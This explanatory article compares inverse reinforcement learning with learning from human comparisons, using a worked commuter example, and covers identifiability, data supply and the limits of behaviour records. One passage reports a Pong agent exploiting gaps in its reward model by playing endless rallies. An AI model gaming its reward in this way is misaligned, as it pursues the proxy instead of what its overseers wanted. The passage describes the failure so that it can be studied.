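# Learning human preferences from behaviour or from comparisons: does the larger supply of behaviour data win?

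## What are inverse reinforcement learning and learning from comparisons?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and learning from comparisons are two methods for working out what people want, in a form that an AI system can act on. Both try to learn a reward function, which scores states, actions or outputs by how much someone wants them. IRL learns from what people do, such as the routes they drive. Learning from comparisons uses people's judgments about which of two results is better. It is the first half of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard stage in training the large language models behind chat assistants.

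Reward functions can be hard to write by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. An engineer would have to compute the score from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that looks about right will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Researchers are therefore interested in learning the function from people instead. Far more records of behaviour than comparisons already exist, so some researchers expect more from IRL.

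### A commuter's choice as a decision process

Suppose a woman travels to work by bus or by bicycle. Her *state* is everything about her situation that is relevant to the choice: where she is, where the bicycle is, whether it is raining, and what the evening forecast is. Her *actions* are taking the bus and taking the bicycle. A *policy* is a rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in every state, such as "cycle unless rain is likely". Each action leads to a new state with some probability, since the forecast may be wrong. The states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Most versions add a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

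Suppose that a dry ride is worth 3 to her, a wet ride −4 and a bus trip 1. This morning is dry, the chance of rain in the evening is 60%, and if she cycles in she must also cycle home. On the morning's reward alone she should cycle. But the evening counts too, and the quantity that includes it goes by the letter Q. Q_R(s, a) is the total reward she can expect, under reward function R, if she takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible afterwards. For a single day, without discounting:

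Q(bicycle) = 3 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−4) = 1.8

Q(bus) = 1 + 1 = 2

So taking the bus is slightly better overall, although she likes cycling in dry weather three times as much. An observer who ignored the evening would misjudge her tastes.

### From behaviour to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed this problem as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in varied circumstances, measurements of what it perceives, and a model of its environment.

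Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They described the complete set of reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. This set is inconveniently large and always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under that reward. They therefore proposed heuristics that pick the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, which linear programming can find efficiently.

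Researchers still face this difficulty and now discuss it as a question of *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one reward function. Data from an optimal policy would not. Brown's university lecture slides, *Inverse RL and Reward Learning from Preferences*, list other reward functions that would fit, including any positive multiple of one that already does. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked around the problem by treating the reward as a weighted sum of features, which for the commuter might be minutes spent in the rain and money spent on fares. If a system's behaviour produces the same average feature totals as the person's, it earns the same reward as she does, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm therefore performs about as well as she does by the standard of her reward function,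 even if it never recovers that function.

Another response is to stop looking for a single answer. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated each action as evidence and computed a probability for every candidate reward function. For a record of states s₁ … s_k and actions a₁ … a_k, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(a_k | s_k, R)

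The left side is the *posterior*, the probability of R given the recorded actions. P(R) is the *prior*, its probability before seeing them. The remaining factors measure how likely each action would have been if R were the person's true reward. Multiplying them is valid only if the person follows the same policy throughout. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume this, and also that she is trying to maximise her total reward and is not just experimenting.

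The formula still needs a value for P(a | s, R). The usual choice is the Boltzmann form:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q_R(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_R(s, b))

The sum in the denominator is over every action b available to her. Better actions are more probable, and the number β (α in the original paper) sets how much more. She picks at random when β = 0, and almost always picks the best action when β is large. With the figures above, she chooses the bus with probability 0.55 at β = 1 and 0.88 at β = 10. A person who chooses by this formula is *Boltzmann-rational*. Without this allowance for error, a single mistake would rule out the true reward function.

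An observer is choosing between two candidate reward functions, R₁ and R₂, and initially considers them equally likely. Under R₁ a wet ride is worth −4 to the commuter, as before. Under R₂ she hardly minds rain, and a wet ride is worth 2, so Q(bicycle) rises to 5.4 while Q(bus) stays at 2. The observer sees her choose bus, bus and bicycle on three mornings with the same forecast. With β = 1 the posterior probability of R₁ is about 99%, because two bus trips would be very unlikely for someone who did not mind rain. With β = 0.1 it is about 56%. Since the record is the same in both cases, the observer's confidence depends almost entirely on how reliably he assumes she chooses.

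Ramachandran and Amir also proved that an agent uncertain between reward functions does best, on average, by following the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward. In their tests, the method came closer to the true reward than the 2000 algorithm did. However, the experts in those tests were simulated agents, and people's rewards are harder to infer.

The third landmark, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), used behaviour from real people. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues built on the feature matching of Abbeel and Ng, in which many different patterns of behaviour match the same totals. From these they chose the pattern with maximum entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the totals require. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a whole path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

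The maximum-entropy model can assign different probabilities from the action-by-action Boltzmann formula, despite their similar form. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road, the action-by-action formula splits the probability evenly at the first junction, giving the separate route 50% and the others 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. Given the start and end of a trip, the maximum-entropy model's predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 77.3% for the action-by-action model and 72.4% for a rule that picks the fastest route. The gain over the action-by-action model was statistically significant, but learning the drivers' preferences at all made more difference than the choice of formula.

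### From comparisons to reward

Suppose somebody asks the commuter directly. Day A is a dry ride in and a wet ride home; day B is the bus both ways. Which is better? The standard formula for her answer comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If the two days are equally good to her, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Under R₁ day A scores −1 and day B scores 2, so she names B with probability 0.95. Under R₂ day A scores 5, and she names B with probability 0.05. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

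Learning from ratings and rankings had a long history before 2017, mostly on small problems. Riad Akrour and colleagues, whose basic approach Christiano and colleagues adopted, had worked in 2012 with rewards built from hand-coded features. The 2017 paper carried the idea over to deep neural networks and gave the method its modern form. Three processes run side by side:

1. A policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the current *reward model* predicts. The reward model is a neural network that stands in for the unknown reward function.
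2. The system cuts short clips, one to two seconds long, from what the policy did. A person sees two of them and picks the better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. The system adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives high probability to the answers collected so far. Technically, it minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for clear-cut answers is the sum of −log P(chosen clip preferred to the other).

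The answers to such questions are *comparison data*. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these answers, which took less than an hour to collect, without a formula for a good backflip or a demonstration of one.

People have to keep comparing behaviour while the policy trains. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what people wanted, and the policy exploited the parts it missed. In the video game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played endless identical rallies.

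For language models, the state is the user's prompt and the action is the whole response. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model to reproduce good answers written by experts. They then fit a reward model to pairs of responses that people have compared. Finally, they train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced by the first step. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, needs no separate reward model. The best policy under such a penalty has an exact formula in terms of the reward, so developers can write the reward in terms of the policy, put that into the Bradley-Terry formula, and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

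### The assumption inside both formulas

The Bradley-Terry formula is equivalent to exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))), which is the Boltzmann form used in IRL, with two options and β = 1. A bus trip and an answer to a question are both choices, so to infer the reward from either one, the learner must assume a rule for how rewards produce choices.

That rule is the *behaviour model*, the assumed process by which a person's preferences, beliefs and limitations lead to their actions. Zeng and colleagues trace the exponential version to research on discrete choice, where such models were first used to study how people judge between sensations and choose among means of urban transport. In one derivation, the commuter sees each option's value with some random error added and picks whichever looks best at that moment. The exponential formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and have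 a Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-like curve, but not if their distribution has another shape.

The plain formula implies that people almost never err when one clip is far better than the other, but real raters make mistakes at a fairly constant rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random. This small correction shows that the method relies on a model of how people answer, even though it appears at first to only ask them for their preferences.

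The IRL formula relies on more assumptions than the comparison formula. The comparison formula contains R, the person's score of the results in front of her. The IRL formula contains Q, which also depends on her expectations about the rain and her ability to plan a day. It also requires knowing her *choice set*, the options she had and knew of. If the bicycle had a flat tyre, the bus trip is no evidence about rain. Zeng and colleagues name the assumption of a fully known choice set as a limitation of learning from choices in this way. A behaviour model suffers from *misspecification* when the true process is not among those it allows, and the reward it yields may then be badly wrong.

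### Imitation, demonstrations and recorded behaviour

Imitation learning is easy to confuse with IRL because it uses the same data, but it copies the policy without inferring a reward. Its simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict the person's action in each state, treating that action as the correct answer. Brown sums up the difference as "How?" for cloning and "Why?" for IRL.

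A clone of the commuter would take the bus on days with a bad forecast and might predict her choices very well. But if the city opened a tram line, the clone would have nothing to copy, whereas a system that had learned how much she minds rain, fares and waiting could work out whether the tram suits her. Cloning also tends to become less accurate over long tasks, because one error leads to situations that the record does not cover. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, cite a result that the proven upper limit on a clone's expected mistakes therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. However, cloning needs no behaviour model and no planning. The first stage of language-model training after the initial training on text, in which the model learns to reproduce experts' answers, is behavioural cloning.

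Behaviour data comes in two kinds. A *demonstration* is behaviour that someone produces on request to show a system how to do a task, as when a driver parks a car while instruments log the steering and braking. *Recorded behaviour* is the trace that people leave while acting for their own reasons, in trips, clicks, edits, videos and texts. Ziebart and colleagues call their taxi routes "demonstrated", but the routes count as recorded behaviour here because the drivers were earning fares.

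Recorded behaviour of this sort is often *self-supervised*, meaning that nobody has to label it. The record of a trip, for example, already contains the turn that the driver took. The car in the parking demonstration supplies pairs of states and actions, but a video of two pilots in a cockpit does not, as Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans explain in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. A person or program must first decide what the pilots did, and whether a nod or a reflex counts as an action.

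## Why does behaviour supply more data, and how much of it can be used?

In 2017, nearly twenty years after he posed the problem of IRL, Stuart Russell argued that most of the data for it already exists. In his slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, he based his plan for safe AI on three ideas, one of which is that "the best source of information about human values is human behavior". Among his reasons for optimism he listed "vast amounts of evidence" about what people do and about their attitudes to what others do.

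In the TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) expected much of this evidence to come from machines reading everything that people have ever written. Most of that, he said, is about people doing things and other people getting upset about it. His essay for Edge, a website that publishes short pieces by scientists, adds whatever people have filmed or directly observed. In one example there, a household robot watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns something about how desirable coffee is, and in what circumstances.

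Steinhardt and Evans make a similar point about IRL, writing that "any record of human behavior is a potential data source". They mention YouTube videos, history books, literature and Facebook's logs of what its users do, which they say provide trillions of data points. Most of their post is about why this data would be hard to use.

### From more data to better learning

Steinhardt and Evans contrast IRL with supervised learning, in which people have to produce many labelled examples for each task. Russell was criticising the habit of writing an AI system's objective by hand, and he gave his talk two months before Christiano and colleagues published their method. None of them was weighing behaviour against comparison data, so the claim that behaviour is the better source is an extension of their argument.

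Russell also counts more than trips and clicks as "behaviour". His slides describe even a reward signal as a human action that carries information about the true reward, and by that standard an answer to a comparison question is behaviour too. The attitudes on his list are closer to comparisons than to actions. For example, a furious letter about a neighbour who never returns borrowed tools records both what the neighbour did and the writer's judgment of it, and nobody had to pay the writer to provide it.

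Applied to the choice between the two methods, the argument goes like this:

1. What people do depends partly on what they want, so a record of an action is some evidence about their preferences.
2. Records of actions exist in enormous numbers, and people produce more of them every day for their own reasons. Comparisons exist only where somebody has asked a person to judge.
3. The more evidence a system has about people's preferences, the more accurately it can learn them.
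4. Therefore a system can learn preferences more accurately from behaviour than from comparisons.

The doubtful step in the argument is from more evidence to more accuracy. An observer will often learn less from a single action than from a single comparison, because people act carelessly and for several reasons at once. Carelessness alone does not seriously weaken the argument. Suppose that two options differ in value by a small amount Δ, and that a person picks the better one with the Boltzmann probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)). An observer who knows β can estimate Δ from n recorded choices with a standard error of about 2 / (β√n). If the commuter answers comparison questions with β = 1 but makes her actual travel choices with β = 0.1, a hundred of her trips give as much information about Δ as one of her answers. At that rate, a trillion records would be as informative as ten billion comparisons.

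The calculation works because the errors are independent and cancel out. It also assumes that each record is a choice between the two options the observer has in mind. If he is wrong about that in the same way every time, his estimate will settle on the wrong value, and more records will make him more confident in it.

How much the supply matters also depends on what the system has to learn. The modest claim that behaviour can provide enough data for a narrow task is fairly safe, but such a task seldom needs trillions of records. Ziebart and colleagues learned useful route preferences from 25 taxi drivers, and Steinhardt and Evans accept that the usual IRL assumptions are reasonable for an expert parking a car, where a simulator can supply the transition probabilities.

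The more ambitious claim is that there is enough behaviour data to learn human values in general. In his talk, Russell's target was a machine that could predict which life someone would prefer, "for any person and for any possible life that they could live". The size of the supply would matter a great deal for this target, because no one could collect comparisons about every possible life.

Russell has also described an intermediate approach. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he suggested that machines could build a general prior about human preferences from books, and then refine it for each person as they learn more about them. In the Bayesian formula for IRL, the books would help to set P(R), and a much smaller record of one person's behaviour would update it. The large supply of data would then only need to show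 what people are usually like, because the machine could learn later that a particular person is, for example, a vegan.

### Why an action is not a label for the reward

Recorded behaviour is self-supervised only in the sense that each record already includes the action to be predicted. Developers can train a system to predict a taxi driver's next turn using as many recorded trips as they can find, then test it on trips they held back.

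A record of behaviour never includes the person's reward function. A trace of a drive doesn't show how much the driver wanted to avoid the motorway, or whether she cared about the toll. Steinhardt and Evans stress that nobody observes a reward function directly. So developers have no held-back rewards to test an inferred one against.

A comparison contains some direct information about the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, "B is better than A" is a noisy reading of whether R(B) is larger than R(A). The rater may be tired or mistaken, but she was trying to judge which option was better, while the commuter on the bus was only trying to get to work. A count of actions and a count of comparisons therefore measure different things, and a table of their sizes is a rough guide at best.

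### How many comparisons are there?

For small tasks, comparisons are cheap enough that a shortage of them is not much of a reason to prefer behaviour. Christiano and colleagues came close to the results of ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks with 700 human comparisons per task. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with more mixed results, and in Qbert the system trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, or less than a cent each, while the computing for one game cost about $25. The researchers concluded that they were close to the point where needing fewer comparisons would save little.

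Language models need far more data, and it costs far more. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert describes a fairly small contract with a data vendor that costs around $500,000 and provides weekly deliveries over six weeks. He adds that some of the money is usually wasted because the early batches have quality problems or the buyer's training pipeline isn't ready for them. He says the largest recent sets of human preferences that developers have released with their models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. Developers haven't published how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much comes from other AI models.

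The largest public collections rely heavily on AI labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) pooled 40 million pairs of answers from more than 40 public sources, which they believed to be the largest curated collection at the time. They put the private dataset behind InternLM2-Reward, an earlier series of reward models, at 2.4 million pairs.

| Data | Size | Who supplied the judgments | Published cost |
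|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (2017), each robotics task | 700 comparisons | People | – |
| Christiano and colleagues (2017), each Atari game | 5,500 comparisons | People | About 0.7 cents per answer |
| InternLM2-Reward (2024), as Liu and colleagues report | 2.4 million pairs | – | – |
| Liu and colleagues (2025), first stage | About 1 million pairs | People and language models together | – |
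| Liu and colleagues (2025), all curated pairs | 26 million pairs | AI models alone for about 96% | – |
| Liu and colleagues (2025), before curation | 40 million pairs | Mostly AI models or other automatic methods | – |
| Facebook's logs (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) | "Trillions" of data points | Nobody: the logs hold actions | A by-product of the service |

On these figures, Facebook's logs alone contain at least 38,000 data points for every curated pair, and about a million for every pair that a person might have labelled. The estimate for the logs is very loose, because Steinhardt and Evans mention it in passing and don't define a data point, which could be a click, a scroll or a page view. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the logs would still contain at least 380 data points for every curated pair.

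The totals also overstate how much comparison data from people has grown since 2017. Liu and colleagues worked in two stages. In the first, people judged a "gold" set of pairs under strict rules, using search engines to check facts and running code to test it. Language models then labelled further pairs, using similar gold examples as a guide. The team trained a reward model on the results, found the gold pairs it got wrong, and looked for more pairs like those. They ran this loop eight times. In the second stage, which involved no people, the trained reward models checked tens of millions of remaining pairs, and language models made new judgments on many of the doubtful ones. Only a small fraction of the 26 million judgments therefore come from people, and the rest are AI models' guesses about what people would say.

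The team's tests also show that more data can do little by itself. In an experiment with an earlier version of the dataset, they added 12 million uncurated pairs and the reward model did not improve on the one they started with. But about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion. Filtering by language models without human guidance raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3.

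How carefully people worked also mattered. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting model by 0.4 points, while those who also had guidelines and tools improved it by 3.2. Liu and colleagues also took pairs they had discarded, swapped the "better" and "worse" answers, and added them to the training data. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. They did not check the reversed labels closely and warn that some will be wrong, but the gain suggests that many labels in public datasets favour the worse answer.

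So if premise 3 means that any additional data helps, it is false even for comparisons. It would be surprising if it held for records of behaviour, which nobody made to reveal preferences.

Comparisons also go out of date. Lambert explains that they work best when people compare answers from the model in training or a closely related one, because models differ in how they tend to answer. A developer who improves a model therefore needs new comparisons of the improved model's answers. The Llama 2 project, for example, collected its data in 14 stages. A record of a bus trip doesn't depend on any model, so it can stay useful when the model changes. But the passenger's tastes may change, and the record may then be evidence only of what she used to want.

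The contrast between free behaviour and costly comparisons has also become less sharp. ChatGPT has sometimes shown its users two answers and asked which they prefer. The image generator Midjourney offers several pictures for each request, and Lambert reports that the company trains its models on users' selections. Each selection is recorded behaviour, since the user just wants a picture, but it is also a comparison for which the company knows exactly which pictures were on offer.

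### What a raw record leaves out

Most records are much less complete than that. Videos and texts do not come divided into states and actions, as with the two pilots in Steinhardt and Evans's example, and they leave out much of the state. A film shows part of a scene and then jumps ahead. A history book may mention that a general retreated but not what he could see. Neither videos nor texts come with the transition probabilities that IRL needs.

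Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, found a way around the problem of missing actions in one setting, the video game Minecraft. There is a huge amount of online video of people playing it, but the videos show only the screen, not the players' key presses or mouse movements. The researchers used a small amount of play with recorded actions to train an *inverse dynamics model*, which works out from the video what the player did at each moment. They then used this model to fill in the actions in the online videos, and trained a policy to imitate the players.

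A small labelled set can be enough because working out an action afterwards is much easier than predicting it. If the character has just jumped, the player almost certainly pressed the jump key. Predicting the jump in advance would require some idea of where the character was trying to go. Once the inverse dynamics model is accurate enough, labelling each further video takes only computing time. The system used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls at 20 steps per second, so an hour of video provides 72,000 pairs of situation and action.

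The resulting policy could do some things in the game straight away. After further training by imitation and reinforcement learning, it could do tasks that reinforcement learning cannot learn from scratch. This is good evidence that the first obstacle to using video can be overcome, at least where the actions are key presses. But Baker and colleagues learned a policy, not a reward function, so the reward for the reinforcement learning stage had to come from somewhere other than the unlabelled videos.

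The method is also harder to apply outside a computer game. A game has a fixed list of controls, and it is easy to record a few people using them, but most of life has no such list. If one of Steinhardt and Evans's pilots hits back at an attacker by reflex, a ready-made program for recognising actions will either count the blow as evidence of his values or ignore it, and the IRL system will rely on that classification. More video would not help correct a mistake, because video does not show the mental process that led to the blow.

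Even a perfect list of actions would leave out the choice set. Under the commuter's first candidate reward function, R₁, she hates cycling in the rain, and under the second, R₂, she hardly minds it. With β = 1, the probability that she takes the bus is 0.55 under R₁ and 0.03 under R₂, so each bus trip multiplies the observer's odds in favour of R₁ by about 17. But if her bicycle had a flat tyre that morning, cycling was not an option and the trip should not have changed the odds. A travel card records the bus trip but not the flat tyre. Two such mornings would wrongly raise the observer's odds by a factor of nearly 300.

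Computer logs are better in this respect because a website can store the page the user saw along with every click and scroll. Steinhardt and Evans consider such logs more promising than books or videos for this reason. The stored page shows what options the site offered, but not whether the user noticed a link at the bottom or what else she could have done instead of browsing.

### Many people briefly, or one person for years

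Most of the large logs also cover many people for a short time each. Suppose a city has a record of one morning's journey for each of a million commuters, all with the same weather forecast, and half of them took the bus while the other half cycled. The commuters may all be indifferent between the two, or half may always take the bus and the other half always cycle. Both explanations fit the record equally well, and adding another million people would not change that. If the city cancelled the bus, indifferent commuters would hardly care, but in the second case half of the commuters would lose the only way of travelling that they like.

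A second morning's record for the same people would show whether they toss a coin or have fixed habits, because coin-tossers would switch about half the time and people with fixed habits almost never would. The city would therefore learn more about this from two mornings for each of 100 people than from one morning for each of a million.

Economists call repeated observations of the same people *panel data*, and observations of different people at each date *repeated cross-section data*. Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the difference with election polls. If a candidate's support rises by two percentage points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. Ordinary polls cannot distinguish these cases because each poll samples different people.

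Plans that take months or years make short records even harder to interpret. If one person is studying tonight and another is at a party, they may want different things from life, or they may have the same plan and be at different stages of it. The second person may have taken her last exam this morning. Background information such as age and occupation would help distinguish these explanations, though Steinhardt and Evans doubt that it would be enough in general.

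Some companies, including Facebook and Google, have records of the same person over many years, but only of what she did online. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who reads course notes and Wikipedia articles most days for a class. The log will probably contain all of that reading, but it is much less likely to contain the exam or the internship she got by doing well in it. An observer who saw so little of what the reading was for might conclude that she simply enjoys it.

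The gaps are also systematic. People who seldom use a computer hardly appear in the logs, and neither do preferences about physical activities. In the discussion after his talk, Russell said that books mostly describe kings, princes and elite white men, and that a machine learning from them would have to allow for this bias.

The missing records are concentrated among particular people and in particular parts of life, so collecting more of the same logs does not fill the gaps. If records were missing at random, the loss would hardly matter. An observer with a trillion records could discard all but one in 40,000 and still have 25 million, about as many as the curated pairs of Liu and colleagues. The large supply is most useful where a service logs nearly everything relevant to a choice. Navigation apps come fairly close, since the map shows which roads the driver could have taken and the phone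 records which ones she took.

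## What does more behaviour buy when the model of the person is right?

More records make an estimate of someone's preferences more precise, as long as the observer is right about how she chooses. Consider the commuter on dry mornings when the forecast gives a 50% chance of rain in the evening. A dry ride is still worth 3 to her, a wet ride −4 and a bus trip 1, so:

Q(bicycle) = 3 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−4) = 2.5

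Q(bus) = 1 + 1 = 2

The bicycle is better by 0.5. She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, so she cycles with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62% of the time. The observer knows her options, the forecast and her β, but he has to work out the difference in value, Δ, from the record. If she cycles on k of n such mornings, he can run the formula backwards:

estimate of Δ = (1/β) × ln(k / (n − k))

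If she rides on 62 mornings out of 100, his estimate is 0.49. By chance, she could easily have ridden on 57 mornings or 67, and his estimate would have been 0.28 or 0.71. The standard error, the typical size of the error in his estimate, is about 1 / (β√(n p(1 − p))), where p is 0.62. That comes to 0.21 after 100 trips and 0.021 after 10,000, so a hundred times the data makes the estimate ten times as precise.

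How much of this precision is useful depends on the decision. A system that suggests either the bus or the bicycle needs only the sign of Δ. After ten trips there is a 13% chance that she has taken the bus more often than the bicycle, which would give the wrong sign, but after 100 trips the chance is below 1%. Suppose instead that the city is considering a bus fare cut worth 0.4 a day to her. After 100 trips the observer's 95% confidence interval for Δ runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, so he can't say whether the cut would make the bus her better option. After 10,000 trips the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.54, and he can say that the cut would not.

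### Unusual mornings and other commuters

Larger records also contain more unusual situations, where people with different tastes are easier to tell apart. A second commuter might value a dry ride at 1.5, a wet ride at 0.5 and a bus trip at 1. When the chance of rain is 50%, a day of cycling is worth 2.5 to her, as it is to the first commuter. Both cycle on 62% of those mornings, so observing a million such mornings would not distinguish them.

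When the chance of rain is 90%, cycling is worth −0.3 to the original commuter and 2.1 to the other woman, so they cycle on 9% and 52% of such mornings, respectively. If one morning in a hundred has this forecast, a record of 100 mornings contains about one, which does little to help the observer tell the women apart. A record of 10,000 contains about a hundred, and he would expect 9 rides from the original commuter and 52 from the other woman. He has to assume that a wet ride is equally unpleasant whatever the forecast said.

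At 220 working days a year, though, 10,000 mornings would take one commuter 45 years. Most of the extra data has to come from other people, whose records can supply the prior that Russell hoped to get from books. Suppose that the observer has only 20 of her mornings, which alone give a standard error of 0.46, nearly as large as Δ itself. Suppose also that he has learned from repeated records of thousands of other commuters that Δ varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.3. Using this prior reduces his uncertainty about her Δ to about 0.25. Without it, he would need 67 of her mornings to be that certain, 47 more than he has.

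They will never be worth much more than that. Data from another million commuters would give more precise estimates of the average and the spread, but the spread is real variation between people, and only her own trips show where she falls in it. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of how researchers learn travel choices from data, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) recommend sharing information across travellers while allowing for individual differences, rather than building a separate model for every traveller, especially when each person's history is short.

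### Where a reward function outlasts a copied policy

A reward function can stay useful where a copied policy fails, as in the earlier case of the new tram line. On a road network, it also involves far fewer quantities to learn. A policy has to give the next turn for every pair of a current road and a destination. A reward function needs one score per turn, and a route planner can add up those scores for any destination. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) puts the number of quantities to learn at around S × A for a reward function and S² × A for a policy, where S is the number of road segments and A is the number of turns available at each. The map in the paper has 200 million segments, so a full policy table would be 200 million times larger than a table of rewards. A driver who avoids a steep lane on her way to the hospital also provides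 evidence about that lane for every other trip that could use it.

Some evidence suggests that this works in practice. In their review, Tran and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Zhao and Liang, who learned a reward function from the GPS traces of Shanghai taxis and used it to predict routes to destinations held out of the training data. Tran and colleagues add that success with new destinations does not show that the same rewards would hold in another city or under new traffic policies.

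*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that compares IRL with older methods from economics, cites a self-driving study by Lu and colleagues. Their system combined imitation with reinforcement learning and had 38% fewer safety failures than imitation alone. That result is a good reason to want a reward function, but it doesn't show that behaviour is the best source for one.

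Using a reward in a new setting also requires knowing how that setting works. Some IRL methods avoid modelling transition probabilities by assuming that people's expectations match the real odds. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this shortcut is not enough to predict people's behaviour once the odds change. If the climate became wetter, the observer would need to know the new chance of rain as well as how much the commuter dislikes rain.

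### What unlimited data leaves open

A longer record leaves some uncertainty unchanged, even when the behaviour model is exactly right. The simplest example comes from Ng and Russell, who found that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour assumed to be optimal. If the observer believes that the commuter always takes the best option, and she cycles every morning, her record fits a Δ of zero, 0.5 or 50 equally well. A system that settled on zero would have no reason to do anything for her.

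The Boltzmann model excludes this solution. If nothing mattered to the commuter, she would cycle half the time, and a long enough record showing 62% rules that out. The rate at which she mistakenly takes the worse option also shows how much worse it is, but only to an observer who knows β, because a Δ of 0.5 with β = 1 and a Δ of 5 with β = 0.1 both produce 62%.

A less obvious ambiguity remains even when β is known. *Potential shaping* changes a reward function by attaching an arbitrary number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. Whoever moves from state s to state s′ receives the potential of the new state and pays back that of the old one:

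R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Give the state "at work with the bicycle" a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0, with no discounting. The dry morning ride is now worth 3 + 10 = 13. The ride home is worth 3 − 10 = −7 if it is dry and −4 − 10 = −14 if it is wet. The commuter appears to adore cycling to work and to hate cycling home in any weather. But the extra 10 always cancels out by the end of the day:

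Q′(bicycle) = 13 + 0.5 × (−7) + 0.5 × (−14) = 2.5

The bus trips are unchanged, so she still cycles 62% of the time, and an observer could not tell from any number of trips which reward function is hers.

Usually this does no harm, because a system that plans with the altered rewards makes the same choices as one that plans with the originals. It can do harm when somebody adds a new reward by hand. Suppose the evening train starts to carry bicycles, and a developer scores the train ride at 1, like the bus. On a dry evening the commuter would rather cycle, which is worth 3 to her. But the altered reward for cycling is 3 − 10 = −7, so the system would send her to the train. The developer needed to score the train at 1 − 10 = −9, but could not have learned this from her record.

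In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much ambiguity different kinds of data leave about the reward function. They assumed unlimited data, a known environment and people who follow the assumed behaviour model perfectly, so their results describe the best that each kind of data can do.

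| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of someone who always chooses optimally | Every reward function that makes the same actions optimal |
| Behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person, β known | Potential shaping; how the reward is divided among the chance outcomes of an action; rewards in situations that she can never reach |
| Boltzmann comparisons of whole courses of events, from a possible starting point | Potential shaping that gives all starting states the same potential; rewards in unreachable situations |
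| Boltzmann comparisons of any fragments of events | Only the rewards of impossible events |
| Comparisons of fragments without any errors | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments more |

Skalse and colleagues also assume that someone who always chooses optimally sometimes takes each of the options that tie for best. Under that assumption, a commuter who never takes the bus is not indifferent between her options, which rules out the all-zero reward.

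Comparisons do better than behaviour in this table because a person can judge part of a day. We can ask the commuter whether she prefers a dry ride or the bus to work, leaving aside the trip home. With her real rewards of 3 and 1, she picks the ride 88% of the time. With the altered rewards of 13 and 1, she would practically always pick it, so we could soon tell the two sets of rewards apart from her answers. We couldn't do this by asking about whole days, because the extra 10 cancels out in every such question.

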